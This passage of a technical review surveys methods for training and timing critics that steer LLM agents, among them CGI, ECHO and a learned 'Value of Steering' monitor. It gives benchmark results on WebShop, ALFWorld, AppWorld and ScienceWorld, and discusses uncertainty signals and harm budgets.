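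GPT-4 wrote the critic's training examples by comparing proposed actions with an expert's solution, and Yang and colleagues kept only those from attempts that succeeded. The agent then went through three rounds of training. In each round it worked with the critic, and its successful attempts supplied two kinds of examples. One kind taught it to complete the task, and the other taught it to turn a critique into a better action. Leaving out some constant terms, the loss to minimise is

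$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid h, c),$$

averaged over the examples. Here $\tau$ is a successful trajectory for task $x$, and $a'$ is the action that the agent took after history $h$ and critiques $c$. A third set of examples, from ordinary conversations, keeps the model from forgetting its general skills.

The table shows average scores on an online shop (WebShop), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft), before any training in using critiques.

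| Critic | Original agent | Agent trained on expert solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| The agent itself | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Trained 8B critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The better agent gained much less from the same critic. On WebShop, GPT-4o's critiques lowered its score from 76.1 to 55.7. This looks like the disruption that Vasudev and colleagues describe, except that these critiques were detailed.

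After three rounds of CGI, the agent scored 74.2 with the critic, compared with 58.2 for an agent trained repeatedly on its own successes without one. The most informative test removed only the first round's examples of critiques and the resulting actions. The average score fell from 68.5 to 50.4, even though the agent still had the critic's help. Evidently, an agent can learn to use criticism separately from learning the task.

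The entire advantage came from ScienceWorld and TextCraft, and according to the paper, 350 of the training simulations came from ScienceWorld's test set. If any of them overlap with the 200 tasks used for scoring, the gain on ScienceWorld is inflated. CGI also takes a lot of compute, because every step requires generating five proposals, five critiques and a final action.

ECHO, the method in *No More Stale Feedback* (ACL 2026), starts from the observation that an agent's mistakes change as it learns, so a critic that stays the same gradually loses its value. It trains the two together. The agent attempts a task and receives a score $s_o$. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the agent starts the task again once with each. The agent's reward is its new score $s_r$, and the critic's reward is

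$$r_c = \ln\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}.$$

The critic earns 0.11 for an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.41 for one from 0.8 to 0.9. The formula is meant to keep the critic looking for small faults when the agent is already doing well. Both models then learn by comparison within the group of eight, as in Caddie.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a critic | 70.6 | 74.1 |
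| ECHO with a frozen critic | 69.5 | 73.0 |
| ECHO | 77.9 | 79.0 |

These are averages over WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a search task. A frozen critic was slightly worse than no critic. Caddie's original critic also lost most of its value once the agent improved.

ECHO's tests also include retries without a critique, the control that *The Intervention Paradox* lacks. Late in training, these retries raised the WebShop score by 0.2 points on average, while retries with a critique raised it by 7.5. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each new attempt fixed the problem named in the critique. The share that did rose from about 75% early in training to more than 90%. All this added roughly 15% to the training time.

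ECHO's critic comments only on finished attempts, so it can't interrupt a good one halfway through. ECHO is therefore good evidence that agents can learn to follow criticism, but weaker evidence that they can learn to ignore a false alarm. CGI's critic works during the task, but Yang and colleagues report only average scores, which don't show how often the critic made an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. An agent that has learned to follow every critique might well be easier for a bad critic to mislead.

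Training can also make a separate critic unnecessary at run time. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, agents learned to write out the reviewer's critique of their mistake, followed by the corrected action. Across four models and two benchmarks, they scored 8.4 points higher on average than agents that learned only the corrected actions. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to decide when to criticise its own work and to act on what it found. The model gained 6.5 points on SWE-bench Pro, where 44% of the original model's attempts had gone wrong in a way it could still have repaired. On SWE-bench Verified, where the share was 18%, it gained 1.3 points, which could be chance.

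## Choosing when and where to intervene

A critic must give good advice at a useful moment. An ordinary test can't identify that moment because each run shows only the outcome of the timing it used. *From Uncertainty to Action* goes back to each step but the last in finished runs, gives the agent help at that step, and lets it continue to the end.

### Four kinds of help at every step

Two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, each attempted 258 AppWorld tasks, 274 ALFWorld games and 400 shopping tasks from WebShop, which makes 1,864 trajectories. To steer at step $t$, the software replayed the first $t$ steps, inserted one message into the agent's prompt and let the agent finish. There were four kinds of message:

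| Kind of help | What the agent received |
|---|---|
| Reflection | Its own model's summary of what the task still requires, with an instruction to reflect like this before every later action |
| Critic feedback | A critique from the same model, which had checked the work in a copy of the environment, and a corrected next action |
| Stronger model | The next action, written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to carry out unchanged |
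| Advice from past failures | A diagnosis and up to three next actions from an advisor with a list of mistakes the agent had made on other tasks, followed by the list |

This took about 82,000 continuations, which works out at 11 steps per run and four continuations per step. If $S(\tau)$ is the final score of the original trajectory and $S(\tau^{m,t})$ is the score after help of kind $m$ at step $t$, the steering outcome is

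$$\Delta_m(\tau,t) = S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau).$$

A shopping run that scored 0.6 without help and 0.9 with it has an outcome of +0.3. A run that gets the full score without help can only stay level or get worse with it, so successful runs show how much harm the help does. The paper calls the collection of these outcomes the stepwise outcome table.

### Uncertainty is a poor guide to timing

Many systems intervene when the agent seems unsure. One study computed 14 signals of uncertainty from the probabilities that the agent's model assigns to tokens. Entropy, for example, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Another signal, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its latest action is correct.

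On AppWorld, the signals from a finished run together predicted whether it had failed, with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But the signals that best detected failed runs were not the best at finding the step where help would work. The correlation between the two rankings of signals was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. P(True) did worse than chance at detecting Qwen's failures (an AUROC of 0.44), yet it identified the helpful steps most consistently for both agents, though only weakly. For advice from past failures, its ranking of the steps in a failed run had a median correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by measured outcome.

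The best step at which to intervene also depended on the kind of help. Within a run, the rankings of steps for any two kinds had an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.19. Correlations between the four kinds were somewhat higher for which runs could be saved (0.17 to 0.66). A schedule tuned for one critic may therefore be wrong for another.

The same signal can even have opposite meanings for different agents. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of help, in which the system tries out several possible actions before the agent commits to one. On a fact-checking task, high entropy correlated with less benefit from this search for Phi-3.5 (−0.16) and more benefit for Llama-3.1 (+0.43). An agent may be unsure because it has several good options, in which case trying them out can show which is best, or because it lacks information, in which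 case the search has nothing reliable to build on.

Li and colleagues' method, DIAL, tests the extra search at random steps to learn whether a higher value of each signal means the search is more or less likely to help a given agent in a given environment. When they reversed these learned directions, success fell by 23 to 37 points in three environments and by less than 3 in the other three. But knowing the direction isn't always enough. In a crafting game where the extra search tends to hurt, Qwen3-4B succeeded 29.8% of the time without it and 23.3% with DIAL.

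### The first mistake can be the wrong place to help

A critic may help more by steering before the agent's first visible mistake than at it. *From Uncertainty to Action* tested steering on AppWorld at steps that a judge had labelled right or wrong in hindsight. Steering at a step judged wrong helped less than steering at one judged right. In the runs that steering could rescue, the first step judged wrong came in the last third, while the most helpful steps to steer were in the middle. An agent that has misunderstood a request can take many reasonable-looking steps before it does something visibly wrong, and by then it may have too little time or information to recover.

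Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, using coding agents that received no advice. They restarted failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from different steps and estimated the chance of success from each one. If a step ruined the attempt, that chance should drop there. Four leading models judged where the attempts went wrong, but the chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps they named. Restarting at a step chosen from the measurements raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a step chosen by a judge lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

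These results apply less to a reviewer that can block a tool call, because it acts before the mistake has any effect.

### Predicting the gain from an intervention

The researchers used the outcome table to train a monitor called Value of Steering, or VoS. For each step, it estimates

$$V_m(\tau,t) = \mathrm{E}\big[\Delta_m(\tau,t) \mid u_1,\dots,u_T\big],$$

the expected change in the final score if help of kind $m$ arrives at that step, given the uncertainty signals $u$ so far. The monitor doesn't read the agent's text. Its inputs are the step number and, for each of the 14 signals, figures such as the current value and how unusual that value is for this run. It learns from successful runs as well as failed ones, so its estimates include the harm.

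VoS can work during a run, using only the steps so far. It can also review the whole run after the agent finishes, go back to the most promising step and have the agent continue from there with the advice. This second option requires an environment that can be reset to an earlier state.

VoS uses only advice from past failures, the kind of help that worked best in nearly every comparison. On AppWorld, Gemma gained 4.6 points when a monitor sent this advice during the run and 0.2 points when the monitor sent critic feedback. Letting the monitor choose the kind of help at each step did no better overall than always sending advice from past failures.

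The researchers tested whether the measured gains were worth collecting by training the same monitor to predict other things. The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks that Gemma completed, which was 69.0% without steering.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Steering after the run | Steering during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the run fails | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Whether steering helps, yes or no | 70.8 | 72.1 |
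| Whether the step is correct | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| The chance of success if left alone | 71.4 | 72.1 |
| The size of the gain | 73.4 | 73.6 |

Predicting failure barely helped in choosing a step in a finished run. The choice of target mattered much less during the run, and the lead of 1.0 to 1.5 points was smaller than the variation between test splits.

Zhang and colleagues saw a much larger effect on ALFWorld, where an expert could take over the task. They scored a success as 1, a failure as −1 and giving up as 0, then subtracted small penalties for handing over and for each step. A controller trained to predict failure fell short of the best available choice by 0.51 on average. A controller with the same inputs and the same kind of model, but trained on the value of handing over, fell short by only 0.09. The expert could rescue many of the failing runs, which probably makes it easier to learn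 when help is useful than it is with written advice.

### A limit on how many good runs to disturb

VoS intervenes only if its estimate reaches a threshold, which it calculates from training runs that succeeded without help. It takes the highest estimate in each of these runs and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, called the harm budget, would have triggered unnecessary advice.

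Suppose ten training runs succeeded, and their highest estimates were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20. A budget of 20% allows the monitor to intervene in two of the ten, so the threshold must be between 0.08 and 0.12, say 0.10. In a new run, the estimates after steps 3 to 6 are 0.04, 0.11, 0.18 and 0.09. A monitor working during the run intervenes after step 4, when the estimate first passes 0.10. One that reviews the finished run goes back to step 5, which has the highest estimate. With a budget of 10%, the threshold would rise to about 0.16. Both monitors would then choose step 5, and neither would intervene in a failing run whose estimates never exceeded 0.15.

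The budget caps the disruption rate, one of the two rates in the threshold rule of *The Intervention Paradox*, because advice can't disrupt a run that doesn't receive it. Gemma completes 69% of AppWorld tasks alone, so a 10% budget puts about 7 tasks in every 100 at risk. The cap isn't guaranteed to hold on new tasks. The researchers tried budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and kept the one that scored highest on the training runs. Removing the budget reduced the gain in nine of the 12 settings.

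### Results in 12 settings

The settings are the combinations of three benchmarks, two agents and the two ways of using VoS. Scores are percentages on each benchmark's own measure. In the fixed-step column, every run received advice once, at a step chosen using the training data.

| Benchmark | Agent | No steering | Fixed step | VoS during the run | VoS after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | above 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
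| | Qwen | 65.5 | 55.6 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 76.6 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| | Qwen | 52.5 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 68.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| | Qwen | 62.5 | 63.9 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

VoS raised the score in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. The two settings with Qwen on ALFWorld account for nearly half of the total gain, and the other ten average 4.9 points. On AppWorld, Qwen gained about one point, which is two or three of the 258 tasks. Steering every run there lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points, so leaving most runs alone helped more than the advice did.

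VoS also beat the best of five existing triggers in 11 settings, by 2.9 points on average. Part of that lead came from better advice. One of the five triggers intervenes when the agent's confidence in its own work is low. When this trigger was paired with reflection and the system chose the step after the run, Gemma completed 68.1% of AppWorld tasks. With the same trigger and advice from past failures, it completed 72.2%, close to the 73.4% for VoS. Qwen, however, completed 64.3% with that trigger and advice, which is worse than with no steering.

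In further AppWorld runs with Gemma, the researchers allowed up to five interventions per task, but those after the first added little. For every method that helped, the first intervention produced at least 70% of the best gain.

### Rerunning without advice

Rerunning an agent from an earlier step can change the result even if the agent receives no message. Both agents always chose the most likely token, so a rerun should in theory repeat the original, but tiny numerical differences can probably change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. To measure the effect of rerunning alone, the researchers also reran the agents from the same steps with no message, then subtracted any change from the result with advice.

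On ALFWorld, this reduced Gemma's gain from steering after the run from 10.7 to 5.0 points, and Qwen's from 25.9 to 17.3. A monitor trained to find the steps where a plain rerun helps improved Gemma's results by 4.6 points and Qwen's by 9.4 without any advice. On AppWorld, Gemma's gain was 5.2 points instead of 4.4, while Qwen's small gain from steering during the run disappeared. VoS was still the best method in 10 of the 12 settings.

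### What an intervention costs

The overhead measure counts extra steps, so the timing of an intervention makes a large difference. If the monitor gives advice after step 8 of a run that would have lasted 20 steps, and the agent then needs another 14, the run ends after 22 steps and the intervention has added two. If the monitor instead waits for the run to end and then returns to step 8, all 14 steps are extra. Writing the advice adds the equivalent of about half a step for Gemma.

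For Gemma on AppWorld, the advice itself made up only about 5% of the tokens used by an intervention, and the agent's own additional work made up the rest. Critic feedback used more tokens, especially for Qwen, where each review took about 20,000, equivalent to 2.3 steps. For Gemma on AppWorld, VoS beat the best score of any rival trigger with less than a third of the tokens.

This measure leaves out the compute needed for the uncertainty signals. Most of them add almost none because the model produces the probabilities anyway. P(True) needs another pass over the agent's prompt, which adds 33 tokens per step if the prompt is cached. Without a cache, it adds about 7,600 tokens per step, which doubles the number the agent's model processes.

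### Fixed schedules and random timing

Intervening at a fixed step sometimes works nearly as well as using a monitor. For Qwen on ALFWorld, it gained 16.5 points, compared with 18.6 for VoS during the run. Qwen fails almost half its games without help, so it had plenty of room to improve. On AppWorld, the same policy did very badly with the same agent.

Results can be sensitive to the step at which the critic intervenes. Polezhaev and colleagues gave agents one critique at a fixed step on MuSiQue, using the supplied passages and the same trained critic throughout. The table shows the percentage of 200 questions that each agent solved.

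| Agent | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.1 | 17.8 | 30.9 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.4 | 35.4 | 41.5 | 36.4 |

Moving the critique from step 3 to step 4 raised the small agent's score by 13 points, far more than the noise in these averages. The best step also differed between the two agents. Some of these effects have a clear cause. On airline tasks, advice at step 2 can keep the agent from pursuing the wrong database entry, but by step 3 the agent may already have committed to it. The researchers could not explain other effects from the transcripts.

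Vasudev and colleagues found that showing their generic warnings at random steps lowered accuracy. Qwen3-8B answered 57% of HotPotQA questions correctly without interruptions, 48.3% with interruptions at a random 20% of steps, and 41.7% at a random 50%. When the system could interrupt only after step 5, the score was 53%. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions at the first two steps, when the agent often had the right answer already. They recommend not interrupting at those steps, and VoS also waits until step 3 when it is used during a run.

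Waiting even longer can work better in open-ended research. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of long web searches and expert-level questions. Confidence at the end separated failures from successes well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no signal they tested exceeded 0.60. The agents changed direction about 8.5 times per run on the hardest searches, so a low score often referred to an approach the agent was about to drop. Flagging every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point would have been right 64% of the time, only slightly better than flagging runs at random, since 62% of all runs failed.

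They then compared making the agent stop and reflect when its confidence was low during the run with letting it finish and restarting the task if its final confidence was low. Restarting was more accurate for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks. On command-line tasks, confidence was a better guide halfway through (0.66 to 0.78), perhaps because an agent that has changed files can switch to a new approach less easily. That makes early intervention more promising for coding than for research, particularly as a coding agent's mistakes are also harder to undo by restarting.

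### Data and access

Building the outcome table takes many agent runs. *From Uncertainty to Action* needs measured outcomes for each combination of benchmark, agent and kind of help, in an environment that allows replays. A developer who has already chosen one kind of help needs about 11 continuations per training task instead of 44. Sampling could reduce this further. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a controller kept 92% of its gain with a quarter of the additional continuations, chosen where its predictions were least certain. But their agents had only a few actions to compare and did not have to find the best step in a whole run.

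VoS also needs the agent's token probabilities, so the researchers tested only open models of moderate size. A developer using a commercial model that doesn't provide token probabilities could ask the agent how confident it is. But Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its AppWorld steps, and a monitor that relied on these reports gained at most about a third as much as VoS.
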